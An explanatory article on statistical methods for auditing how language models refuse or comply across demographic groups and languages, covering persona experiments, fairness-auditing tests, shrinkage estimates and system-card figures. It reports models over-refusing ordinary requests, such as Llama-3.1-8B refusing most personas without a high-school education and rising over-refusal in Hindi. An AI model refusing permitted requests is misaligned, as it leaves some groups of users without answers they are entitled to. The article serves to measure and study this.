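In an experiment first published in December 2025, language models filled in a questionnaire on abortion stigma that 627 American women had answered. The researchers invented 627 women, or *personas*, with the same shares of each age group, ethnicity, level of education and other characteristics as in the original sample. The prompt told the model that it was one of these women and listed her characteristics. Each model answered three times for every persona.

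Of the models tested, including GPT-5.4 and a larger Llama, only Llama-3.1-8B ever refused. It refused at least once for 61.2% of the personas without a high-school education, 34.8% of those who had finished only high school and 4.2% of those with some college. It refused at least once for 60.0% of the personas aged 15 to 18. Rates for a single run would be roughly half as high, because the model usually answered on another try for a persona it had refused.

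The data only partly support the researchers' conclusion that safety filters most affected personas with signs of social vulnerability, such as youth, little education and strong religious belief. Llama's refusal rate was 17.3% for college graduates, four times the rate for women with some college, and 24.0% for the non-religious, three times the rate for the somewhat religious.

Age and education are also hard to separate. At least 28 of the 35 teenage personas had no more than a high-school education, and some of Llama's refusals included the explanation that the request involved a minor. But age can't be the whole explanation. Even if all 21 teenagers whom Llama refused were among the 49 personas without a high-school education, Llama would still have refused 9 of the remaining 28 personas in that group (32%).

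Experiments on older models in 2024 had broadly similar results. Some chatbots refused or erred more often when a user claimed to be foreign or poorly educated, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse forbidden requests from personas who were young, female or Asian-American. GPT-5.4 showed no problems on one questionnaire, which is encouraging but doesn't retest those findings. All these experiments compared groups only on finished models, so the gaps they found may or may not come from safety training.

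### What invented users can't show

Llama was role-playing these women rather than answering them, and a model that won't speak as a pregnant teenager might still answer a teenager's question about pregnancy. Real users also seldom start by listing their characteristics, and instead reveal them gradually through their spelling, worries and requests.

A model's answers in character also don't resemble those of the people it imitates. In the original survey, 36% of the women said they had never withheld information about their abortion from someone close to them. No model chose that answer for any persona. Black women in the survey worried less about being judged than white women did, but four of the five models in the first version of the experiment gave Black personas more worries than white ones.

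The invented sample may not reflect how characteristics combine in real people, because the original survey published only the share of each characteristic and the researchers had to pair them largely at random. A result for young, very religious graduates would describe a group that may hardly exist. Personas are best for showing that a stated characteristic changes a model's behaviour, because the rest of the prompt can stay the same. An auditor needs real conversations to estimate how many real users have the problem.

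### Whose feedback trains the model

Ratings from different groups can also teach a model different things. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that some would be offensive.

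The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on feedback from one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

| Feedback compared | Outcome | Difference (points) | Published p-value | More cautious p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
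| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −3.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Each difference is an average over the seven models from a *random-effects meta-analysis*, a method that medical researchers use to combine trials. Each model's result gets the weight

weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

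where s is the standard error of that model's result and τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect from model to model. If the effect hardly varies, the most precise results dominate. If it varies a lot, all seven count almost equally and the pooled standard error grows, as it should for a claim about models in general. But seven models give only a rough estimate of τ². Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution, as for the three training runs in the multilingual study, gives the larger p-values in the last column. The effects are probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

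In all three comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Women had rated the original answers more toxic than men did, and white and liberal participants had rated them less emotionally aware than Black and conservative participants did. Harsher ratings may simply push a model further from its old behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that any group of users gets a worse model. To show that, Black and conservative participants would have to rate the new answers themselves, but GPT-4o-mini scored all the new answers by one standard.

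How raters' disagreements were handled mattered more than which group of raters was chosen. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, but training on the majority's view cut it by only 15.8. A developer who discards minority ratings may therefore lose much of the reduction in toxicity. Refusal was not among the measured outcomes, so the effect of these choices on harmful compliance or over-refusal remains unknown.

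### Groups that ask for different things

In real conversations, a group's refusal rate depends on both how the model treats the group and what the group asks for. Suppose a model refuses 2% of everyday requests and 20% of sensitive ones, regardless of who asks. If 40% of teenagers' requests and 10% of adults' requests are sensitive, the model refuses 9.2% of teenagers' requests and 3.8% of adults', even though it treats both groups the same.

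The standard remedy is to calculate each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of requests. With a common mix of 25% sensitive requests, both rates become 6.5%. Al Hasan and Biswas made this adjustment for about 250,000 statements about 13 social groups, half of them toxic. The groups here are those that the prompts mention, not the people who write them. The researchers report the raw rate minus the adjusted one, which equals

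(t_G − t) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)

where t_G is the toxic share of the prompts about group G, t is the toxic share overall, and both refusal rates are for prompts about G. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the groups with some of the largest values.

| Group mentioned | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with physical disabilities | +1.16 | +1.12 | −0.04 |
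| Latino people | +0.76 | +0.74 | 0.00 |
| Jewish people | −0.51 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
| LGBTQ people | −0.94 | −0.85 | +0.03 |
| Women | −0.96 | −0.69 | +0.09 |

The formula shows that the gap measures only the mix of prompts, although the paper's caption describes positive values as over-protection. A group with an average share of toxic prompts has a gap of zero however badly the model treats it. An auditor should discard the part of a raw difference that the gap accounts for.

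The difference in refusal rates that remains after accounting for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts can be much larger. Among harmless prompts alone, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 8.6% overall.

In the adjusted data, only six of the models complied with toxic prompts about mental disability more often than their own average. Al Hasan and Biswas nonetheless conclude that models consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people. Their most striking figure is for Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 4.22% of toxic prompts overall, but a comparison of 13 groups across more than 20 models will always produce some dramatic figure.

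When testing an update, the simplest way to keep the mix of prompts constant is to give the old and new versions the same prompts. An auditor who has to use real conversations should report both the raw change and the change adjusted for topic. If an update makes a model refuse more questions about contraception, the adjusted figure could show that the model treats young women and older men alike on each topic, but young women would still lose more answers because they ask about contraception more often.

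### More groups than people

The four main characteristics in the abortion survey (age, ethnicity, education and religiosity) have 5, 5, 4 and 3 categories. These give 300 complete combinations, with an average of two personas each. If an auditor also counts broader groups, such as all Black women or all Black women under 25, the total is 719 groups for 627 personas.

Each persona belongs to 15 of these groups, so the tests are not independent. If Llama happens to refuse for a few very religious teenagers, the rates for teenagers, for very religious women and for their combination all rise together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, devised a method for such cases. It relies on the *bootstrap*, which estimates the noise in a result by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. For refusals, the method has five steps:

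1. For each group, subtract a target, such as the average refusal rate, from the group's own rate. The result is the group's gap.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest gap that would be acceptable.
3. From the n records, draw n at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate every gap. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Find the median distance between a group's resampled gaps and its observed gap, and divide it by 0.674. This gives the standard error s, because half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.674 standard errors of the centre. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (gap − tolerance) / s.
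5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The next table applies the method to six of the 17 single-characteristic groups in the survey, with Llama's average refusal rate of 17.1% as the target. The standard errors come from a formula and should be close to bootstrap estimates.

| Group | Personas | Refused | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value, tolerance 0 | p-value, tolerance 5 |
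|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school education | 49 | 61.2% | 44.2 | 6.6 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| High school only | 115 | 34.8% | 17.7 | 3.8 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Aged 40 or over | 79 | 34.2% | 17.1 | 4.9 | <0.001 | 0.006 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 32 | 25.0% | 7.9 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Not religious | 96 | 24.0% | 6.9 | 3.9 | 0.040 | 0.32 |
| Black | 187 | 17.6% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

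With the false discovery rate capped at 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the procedure flags six of the 17 groups: the first three in the table, plus teenagers, the very religious and women of "other" ethnicity. With a tolerance of zero, it also flags the non-religious, but only barely.

Cherian and Candès tried the method on COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly rated African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The researchers tested combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 people, looking for false positive rates more than 5 points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants it found high rates mainly in the young, an age pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

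Overlapping groups such as young men, young Black men and young Black people may all be flagged because of one underlying problem. The false discovery rate is calculated over groups rather than causes, so the number of flags can exceed the number of separate problems.

### When the guarantee holds

Cherian and Candès proved that the expected share of false flags stays below the cap in large samples if four conditions hold. No group may be vanishingly small, outcomes must vary within each group, and the target must be known in advance. The fourth condition is that either the groups don't overlap or the outcome has only two values, such as refused and answered. A two-valued outcome makes the p-values of overlapping groups positively dependent, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid under that kind of dependence.

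An audit of an update can easily violate the last condition. If each prompt's score is the change in refusal from the old version to the new one, it can take three values (−1, 0 and +1), and the proof no longer covers overlapping groups. Using the average as the target violates another condition, because the auditor has to estimate that average from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work anyway, and their simulations support this. In 1,000 simulated audits of an income-prediction model, with 100 records each and a cap of 10%, the share of false flags was 4.5% against a fixed target and 0.3% against the estimated average. The rates were low because few groups had gaps exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

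The records must also be independent, so an auditor who has several requests from one user should resample whole users, just as with paraphrases of one request. If software searches for badly treated groups instead of taking them from a list, Cherian and Candès recommend finding the groups in one half of the data and testing them in the other. The sixteen-language experiment went wrong because it used the same data for both steps.

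### Flagging without resampling

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a calculation that needs no resampling. Normally every record has the same weight, 1/n. To test whether a set of gaps could be the true one, the method finds new weights that make the data show exactly those gaps while staying as nearly equal as possible. If only very unequal weights will do, the data contradict the proposed gaps. The measure of inequality is

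ℓ = −2 × sum of log(n × wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of record i. For m groups and the true gaps, ℓ follows a known distribution in large samples, chi-squared with m degrees of freedom, so the auditor can read off a p-value directly.

In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the method was several orders of magnitude faster than the bootstrap, and its confidence intervals contained the true value at closer to the intended rate. It also worked better on skewed data than an ordinary t-test. The bootstrap can be inaccurate in small samples. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, bounds meant to hold for every group at once 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 records, and reached 90.5% only with 1,600.

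Overlap causes a different problem for the joint test of all groups, whose proof requires that no group's data be a combination of the others'. An auditor who includes every age group and every level of education violates this requirement when no user's age or education is missing, because the age groups add up to everyone and so do the levels of education. Leaving out one level of education solves the problem. Flagging is less affected because it tests each group separately before applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

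### Testing against zero and against a tolerance

With enough data, a test against zero will nearly always detect a gap, however small. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 0.59% of the toxic prompts about Jewish people, compared with 0.22% overall. With almost 10,000 such prompts, that gap is nearly five standard errors from zero, but it is only 0.37 percentage points. It would not be flagged under a tolerance of one percentage point, but it might be under a tolerance set as a ratio, since the rate is 2.7 times the average. A ratio may be the better scale for severe harms.

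A tolerance also lets an auditor clear a group, which a test against zero cannot do. Tang and colleagues issue a certificate of fairness when the confidence interval for a gap includes zero. For the 32 Asian and Pacific Islander personas, the interval runs from about −7 to +22 points, so the group would pass even though Llama might refuse it more than twice as often as average. Smaller audits produce wider intervals, so under this rule a developer can make a pass more likely by testing fewer personas.

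Cherian and Candès instead certify a group only if the whole plausible range of its gap is acceptable. They treat a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate but limit only the share of flags that are false. To set the bounds, they scale each group's deviation for group size in every resample and record the largest. Overlapping groups tend to deviate together, so the margin is narrower than Bonferroni's.

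### Does a demand for significance abandon small groups?

Strict rules can hide harm to small groups here too. If Llama's true refusal rate for a group is 15 points above average and the tolerance is 5 points, the procedure would flag that group about 98% of the time with 187 personas, but only about 30% of the time with 32.

If developers flagged every group whose observed gap exceeded the tolerance, whether or not the gap was statistically significant, small groups would produce most of the false alarms. A group of 32 that Llama treated exactly like everyone else would show a gap of over 5 points 22% of the time, compared with under 2% for a group of 187. If developers learned that flags for small groups were usually false alarms, they might stop investigating them.

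Part of the dispute comes from forcing every group into one of two categories. With Bonferroni's correction for 17 groups and the same tolerance of 5 points, six of the survey's groups are cleared, including white women and people with some college, and six are flagged. The other five are undecided: Black women, Asian and Pacific Islander women, college graduates, the non-religious and women aged 30 to 39. A two-way rule would label each of these five as harmed or safe, although the data support neither label.

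The third category changes who is disadvantaged by a small sample. A developer that can't release an update while a group is undecided has a reason to collect more data on that group. This is easy with personas or written prompts but may be impossible with real users. If the group has only 32 of them, the auditor has to decide how much to infer about them from the results for other groups.

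## Shrinkage: estimating effects for small groups

*Shrinkage*, which pulls noisy estimates toward the average across groups, is a standard way to estimate effects for small groups. It reduces the average error and the number of false alarms from small groups. But it can understate real harm to a group that fine-tuning affected differently from the rest.

### Why the most extreme result is usually exaggerated

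Suppose an update raises over-refusal by 2 percentage points on average, and its true effects in ten languages vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points. An auditor measures each effect with a standard error of 8 points. The largest of the ten measured increases will be about 16 points on average, but the true increase in that language will average only about 5. The language with the largest measured increase tends to have both a larger true effect and a positive measurement error. Because the errors vary twice as much as the true effects, most of the 14-point excess over the average effect is error.

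### The formula

The normal model assumes that each group's true effect comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance t². It also assumes that the group's observed effect varies around its true effect with variance s², where s is the standard error of the group's measurement.

Now consider an estimate that goes a fraction w of the way from the average to the observation:

estimate = m + w × (observed − m)

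If w is 1, the auditor reports the raw result, and if w is 0, every group gets the average. The observed effect is the true effect plus an error e, so the estimate misses the true effect by

w × e − (1 − w) × (true − m)

The error and the true effect are independent, so the average squared miss is

w²s² + (1 − w)²t²

This is smallest when its derivative is zero, which means ws² = (1 − w)t², or w = t² / (t² + s²). The best estimate is therefore

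estimate = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (observed − m)

Bayes' theorem leads to the same formula, because the shrunken estimate is also the average true effect among groups with that observed effect. The true effects of those groups vary around the estimate with a standard deviation of s√w, which is always smaller than s.

The table applies the formula to two languages that both show an increase of 10 points, with m = 2 and t = 4.

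| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 2 | 8 |
| Weight on the language's own result | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shrunken estimate | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% interval, raw | 6.1 to 13.9 | −5.7 to 25.7 |
| 95% interval, shrunken | 4.9 to 11.9 | −3.4 to 10.6 |

The lower estimate for Language B doesn't rule out a problem, since its interval still includes an increase of 10 points. The spread t measures how unevenly the update affected the groups. If t is zero, every observed difference between them is noise.

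### Estimating the average and the spread

An auditor doesn't know m or t in advance. *Empirical Bayes* estimates them from the same results and puts them into the formula. The observed effects vary because the true effects vary and because the measurements are noisy, so a simple estimate is

t² = variance of the observed effects − average of s²

with zero in place of a negative result. A *full Bayesian* model starts with a probability distribution for m and t, called a *prior*, updates it with the data, and averages over all the values that remain plausible.

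The two methods can give quite different answers when there are few groups. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a classic example in which eight American high schools ran separate experiments on coaching for the SAT, a university entrance test. The variance of the eight measured effects is 109 and the average squared standard error is 166, so the estimate of t is zero. Empirical Bayes then gives every school the same effect. The table shows four of the schools.

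| School | Measured effect (test points) | Standard error | Empirical Bayes | Full Bayes (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 11 (8) |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 10 (7) |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 5 (6) |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 6 (8) |

A spread of exactly zero would mean that coaching worked equally well everywhere, and eight noisy results aren't enough to establish that. The full Bayesian analysis also allows for spreads of up to about 10 points, so School A keeps a small advantage. Full Bayes also lets an auditor report, say, a 90% chance that over-refusal rose by more than 5 points in Kannada. Arawjo notes that this is closer to how people already misread ordinary confidence intervals.

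*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's full Bayesian framework for testing AI systems. The framework is designed for results with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions within topics, and for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. The paper's first example has far more data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The paper describes conventional error bars as much too narrow, but it compares conventional bars of one standard error with Bayesian 95% intervals. A conventional 95% interval for coding would be ±2.8 points, slightly wider than the Bayesian one.

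Overall accuracy is 78% if every question counts equally, but about two thirds if the two subjects count equally, as in HiBayES. An auditor must make the same choice when defining m. If most of the prompts are in English and every prompt counts equally, m will mostly reflect the English result, and shrinkage will pull the estimates for languages with few prompts toward it.

### Thirty-two groups of diabetes patients

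To test whether shrinkage helps, a researcher needs to know the true rates. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. They trained a simple program to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and imagined a hospital that offered extra care to the 20% with the highest scores. They treated the program's results on 73,988 admissions as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and tried to recover the true rates for 32 combinations of race, age and sex.

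Even a sample of 5,000 leaves some combinations of traits nearly empty. One sample had 2,689 women, including 620 over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients. If the program selects 20% of a group, a rate measured on six patients has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

The study compared five methods:

| Method | Estimate for one group |
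|---|---|
| Standard | Uses only that group's patients |
| Model-based metrics | Models the program's risk scores and calculates the rates from that model |
| James-Stein | Moves all groups toward the average by the same fraction |
| Empirical Bayes | Moves groups toward the average, small ones by a larger fraction |
| Structured regression | Moves groups toward a prediction from their characteristics |

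*Structured regression* predicts each group's rate from its race, age and sex, from medical facts such as earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for each of the 32 groups. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum over groups of (predicted rate − observed rate)² / s² + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

The separate terms reproduce the raw rates when λ is zero, while a very large λ shrinks all the coefficients to zero and gives every group the same average. The researchers chose a value in between by testing predictions on held-out data. The estimate for elderly Hispanic women can therefore draw on data from other elderly patients, other Hispanic patients and other women, instead of from everyone equally.

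On six measures, including the selection rate and the share of returning patients whom the program missed, the last three methods in the table had substantially smaller errors than the first two. The improvement was greatest for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for these groups and empirical Bayes was slightly better for larger ones, but the differences among the three methods were small. Structured regression also has reliable confidence intervals, which are up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

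All these methods need a realistic s, which is hard to get for small groups. If a model refuses none of ten prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the estimate for the group with the least data would not shrink at all. Herlihy and colleagues avoided this by estimating one variance from all the groups and dividing it by each group's size. Intervals based on a separate variance for each group contained the true value much too rarely.

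Related data points cause a similar error. In a second dataset, 4,282 recordings for testing speech recognition came from only 105 speakers. When the researchers counted speakers instead of recordings, the standard errors grew and the estimates for the two extreme groups, Black men and white women, moved closer to the average. Test prompts can also resemble one another. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar prompts in four sets of attacks on language models and found that the usual count overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the count is too high by a factor of 4, a reported standard error of 4 points should be 8. In the example with m = 2 and t = 4, a raw increase of 10 points would then shrink to 3.6 instead of 6.

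### Does shrinkage replace corrections for multiple tests?

A classical correction such as Bonferroni's leaves every estimate where it is and makes the intervals wider. Shrinkage moves the estimates closer together. Gelman and colleagues argue that this usually makes a separate correction unnecessary. For two groups with the same standard error, shrinkage reduces the difference between them by a factor of w but its standard error only by a factor of √w, so

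shrunken z = raw z × 1 / √(1 + s²/t²)

With t = 4 and s = 8, the raw z must reach 4.4 for the shrunken z to reach 1.96. With s = 2, a raw z of 2.2 is enough. The test is therefore stricter when more of the variation is noise, and its strictness doesn't depend on how many comparisons the auditor makes.

They tested this by simulating the eight schools 1,000 times and comparing all 28 pairs in each simulation.

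| True spread between schools | Estimates | Significant comparisons | Share of these with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Raw | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Shrunken | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Raw | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Shrunken | 3% | 96% |

With a true spread of 5 points, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of simulations using the raw estimates and in 5% using the shrunken ones. But shrinkage can also produce more findings than a classical correction. For average mathematics scores, which differ widely between American states, the shrinkage model supported a larger number of confident comparisons than a procedure that controls the false discovery rate.

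The argument also rests on Gelman and colleagues' doubt that any two groups ever have exactly equal effects. They therefore worry less about false positives than about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong. That seems reasonable for safety updates, which are unlikely to affect two languages identically. But a developer who has promised to limit the chance of wrongly blocking a release still needs a procedure that guarantees the limit, and shrinkage does not guarantee it for a particular set of tests.

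The protection shrinkage gives depends on the model. The simulations drew the schools' true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes, which is close to a best case. The model also treats the groups as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data we have no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as exchangeable. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't shrink estimated effects on harmful compliance and over-refusal toward a common average.

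Luettgau and colleagues oversimplify when they write that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in one model. A single regression without shrinkage does the same and gives no protection against false positives. Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is worse, because it requires only that the narrower interval lie entirely inside the wider one. If over-refusal changed by 0 ± 1 points in English and by 5 ± 15 in Kannada, the rule would call the changes equivalent. An auditor who used fewer Kannada prompts would get a wider interval, which would make the rule easier to satisfy.

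### When one group really is harmed

Suppose an update leaves over-refusal unchanged in nine languages and raises it by 20 points in the tenth. With a standard error of 6 points in each language, empirical Bayes would typically estimate an average effect of 2 points and a spread of 6.3, which gives a weight of 0.53 on each language's own estimate. The expected estimate for the harmed language is then 2 + 0.53 × 18, or about 11.5 points, which is over 40% below the true effect.

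This would still count as a success by the usual measure, because the average squared error over the ten languages falls by half. The typical error drops from 6 points to 3.3 in the nine unaffected languages but rises from 6 to 9.1 in the harmed one. Herlihy and colleagues averaged their errors over groups, so their results can't rule out that some groups fared worse.

Wolbers and colleagues measured this bias. In one scenario, they simulated 1,000 trials, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug cut the rate of relapse or death by about a third overall but had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients. The table shows the drug's estimated effect in that subgroup.

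| Method | Apparent reduction (truth: 0%) | 95% intervals containing the truth | Subgroup correctly ranked worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw subgroup result | 0% | 95% | 51% |
| One characteristic at a time, weak shrinkage | 9% | 93% | 63% |
| One characteristic at a time, strong shrinkage | 20% | 82% | 67% |
| All characteristics together, weak shrinkage | 17% | 81% | 65% |
| All characteristics together, strong shrinkage | 21% | 73% | 65% |
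| Overall result for everyone | 32% | 15% | (no ranking) |

Shrinkage made a useless drug look somewhat useful in this subgroup, but it also identified the subgroup as the worst one more reliably than raw rankings did. Raw rankings often put a small subgroup last by chance, and shrinkage pulls such chance results toward the average more strongly than it pulls a real problem in a large subgroup. A harmed group much smaller than 30% of the patients would benefit less from this, and its estimate would be more biased.

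In whichever subgroup looked worst, raw estimates instead overstated the rate of relapse or death with the drug, relative to the rate without it, by about a third on average, and only 81% of their 95% intervals contained the true value. With shrinkage, the average error ranged from 8% too low to 12% too high, and 89% to 93% of the intervals contained the true value. Across all the researchers' scenarios, shrinkage reduced overall error by 8% to 43%.

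In a real trial, nobody knows which of these errors is occurring. GALLIUM compared two treatments for a type of lymphoma in 1,202 patients, and the newer one reduced the rate of relapse or death by 34%. Among low-risk patients, who had only 40 such events, it seemed to raise the rate by 17%. Shrinkage turned this increase into a reduction of between 11% and 32%, depending on the method and the prior. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) reports an interaction test p-value of 0.14 and no prior clinical reason to expect a difference between risk groups. The apparent increase was therefore likely due to chance, but a reduction of 32% is nearly the overall figure and reflects the prior at least as much as these patients' own results.

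### Priors that let outliers escape

A normal prior makes very unusual groups almost impossible, so the formula shrinks large and small deviations by the same fraction. A prior with heavier tails allows for a few groups that may be far from the average while most are close to it. Suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points in nine out of ten languages and 15 points in the rest, with a mean of zero in both sets. The table compares this prior with a normal prior of the same overall variance, for a standard error of 6 points.

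| Observed change | Shrunken with the normal prior | Shrunken with the heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| +8 points | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| +20 points | +8.4 | +13.4 |

Under the heavier-tailed prior, 8 points is probably noise and 20 points is probably an exception. The *horseshoe* prior works similarly. Wolbers and colleagues used it in their models with all characteristics together, which ranked the useless subgroup worst in 65% of trials, compared with 62% for the same kind of model with a normal prior. But a bias of 17% to 21% remained, as the table of trial results shows. A heavier tail reduces shrinkage only for results that are large relative to the noise, so it does little for a moderately harmed group with few prompts.

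### Pooling related languages

Another remedy is to pull each language toward a better target than the overall average. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, looked for such targets in the results of seven open-weight models on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning in 63 languages. After adjustment for model and test, the standard deviation between languages was 7.8 points on knowledge and 8.8 on reasoning. Script, language family, distance from English and the amount of available text explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge and 92% on reasoning, which left standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.1 points.

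If the same were true of safety, estimates for small groups would improve considerably. With a standard error of 8 points and a spread of 7.8, shrinkage toward the overall average leaves a typical error of 5.6 points. Shrinkage toward a prediction that reduces the spread to 3.5 leaves 3.2 points, ignoring any error in the prediction. It would also hide less of the harm shared by several related languages, because the estimate for Kannada would move toward those for Telugu and Tamil instead of toward the one for English.

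However, Uppadhyay and colleagues measured accuracy in finished models, and the effects of a safety update may not follow language families. Even for accuracy, particular models were about 5 points better or worse in particular languages for reasons that none of these features explained. A fault that one update introduces in one language would probably also be unexplained by these features, and pooling by family would still hide part of it.

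The spread among groups is also hard to estimate when a pool contains only a few of them. Uppadhyay and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of script and language family on text generation, for which they had only 12 languages, all from India. Wolbers and colleagues found that models with only a few groups depended more on the prior. They suggest basing the prior's scale on the overall effect that the trial was designed to detect, and repeating the analysis with other priors. An auditor should also specify the language families in the preregistered plan.

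### Publishing both estimates

Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates alongside the raw ones. The raw estimate is unbiased for a group chosen in advance, so it is fairer for describing what happened in a single language, such as Kannada. The shrunken estimates are better for ranking many groups and for judging whichever one looks worst. If an auditor publishes only the shrunken estimates, readers can't tell whether a language's estimate is close to the average because the update affected it like the others or because the audit had too few prompts to detect a difference.

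An auditor can also use a disagreement between the raw and shrunken estimates to decide where to collect more data. With a tolerance of 5 points, Language B's raw estimate of 10 exceeds the limit, but its shrunken estimate of 3.6 does not. Sixteen times as many prompts would reduce the standard error from 8 points to 2. If the raw estimate were still 10, the shrunken estimate would rise to 8.4, and both would exceed the limit.

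## What one developer reports by language when it replaces a model

An interaction test requires a rate and a standard error for every group, both before and after an update. Developers have these figures but rarely publish them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some in its *system cards*, the test reports that accompany new models.

### Three replacements in seven languages

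Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, gives results for harmful and harmless requests in seven languages for that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, does the same for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, compares that model with Opus 4.6, until then the company's most capable. Only selected partners received Mythos Preview, so it did not replace Opus 4.6 for the public. Each card reports results from the same test for all its models, so an auditor can calculate uneven effects across languages.

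The first table shows harmful compliance in percent, calculated as 100 minus Anthropic's rate of harmless responses.

| Language | Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 → 0.89 | 1.42 → 0.61 | 1.63 → 2.36 |
| Arabic | 0.18 → 0.13 | 1.87 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 2.10 |
| Chinese | 0.34 → 0.36 | 2.73 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 2.47 |
| French | 0.18 → 0.28 | 1.59 → 0.72 | 0.84 → 2.22 |
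| Korean | 0.36 → 0.28 | 2.98 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 1.99 |
| Russian | 0.41 → 0.39 | 2.02 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 2.03 |
| Hindi | 0.17 → 0.22 | 2.13 → 0.20 | 0.41 → 1.94 |
| All seven | 0.31 → 0.36 | 2.11 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 2.16 |

The second shows over-refusal, also in percent.

| Language | Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.21 | 0.39 → 0.03 |
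| Arabic | 1.35 → 1.09 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 1.09 → 0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.79 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.34 | 0.57 → 0.08 |
| French | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.09 → 0.24 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| Korean | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.07 → 0.43 | 0.81 → 0.08 |
| Russian | 0.46 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.05 |
| Hindi | 1.49 → 1.06 | 0.13 → 0.94 | 1.11 → 0.06 |
| All seven | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.41 | 0.71 → 0.06 |

A new model differs from the old one in much more than its safety training, so these are the effects of the whole replacement.

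Sonnet 4.6 was safer than its predecessor in every language, but the improvement was larger in Korean (2.3 points) than in English (0.8 points). Hindi speakers got more protection but also more needless refusals. The over-refusal rate rose by 0.8 points in Hindi and 0.2 points in English.

Anthropic's table shows that with Opus 4.6, over-refusal fell in six languages but rose by two thirds in English. Anthropic reports a small overall reduction and calls the trend consistent across languages, despite the increase in English. It also notes that refusals were more common in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other languages.

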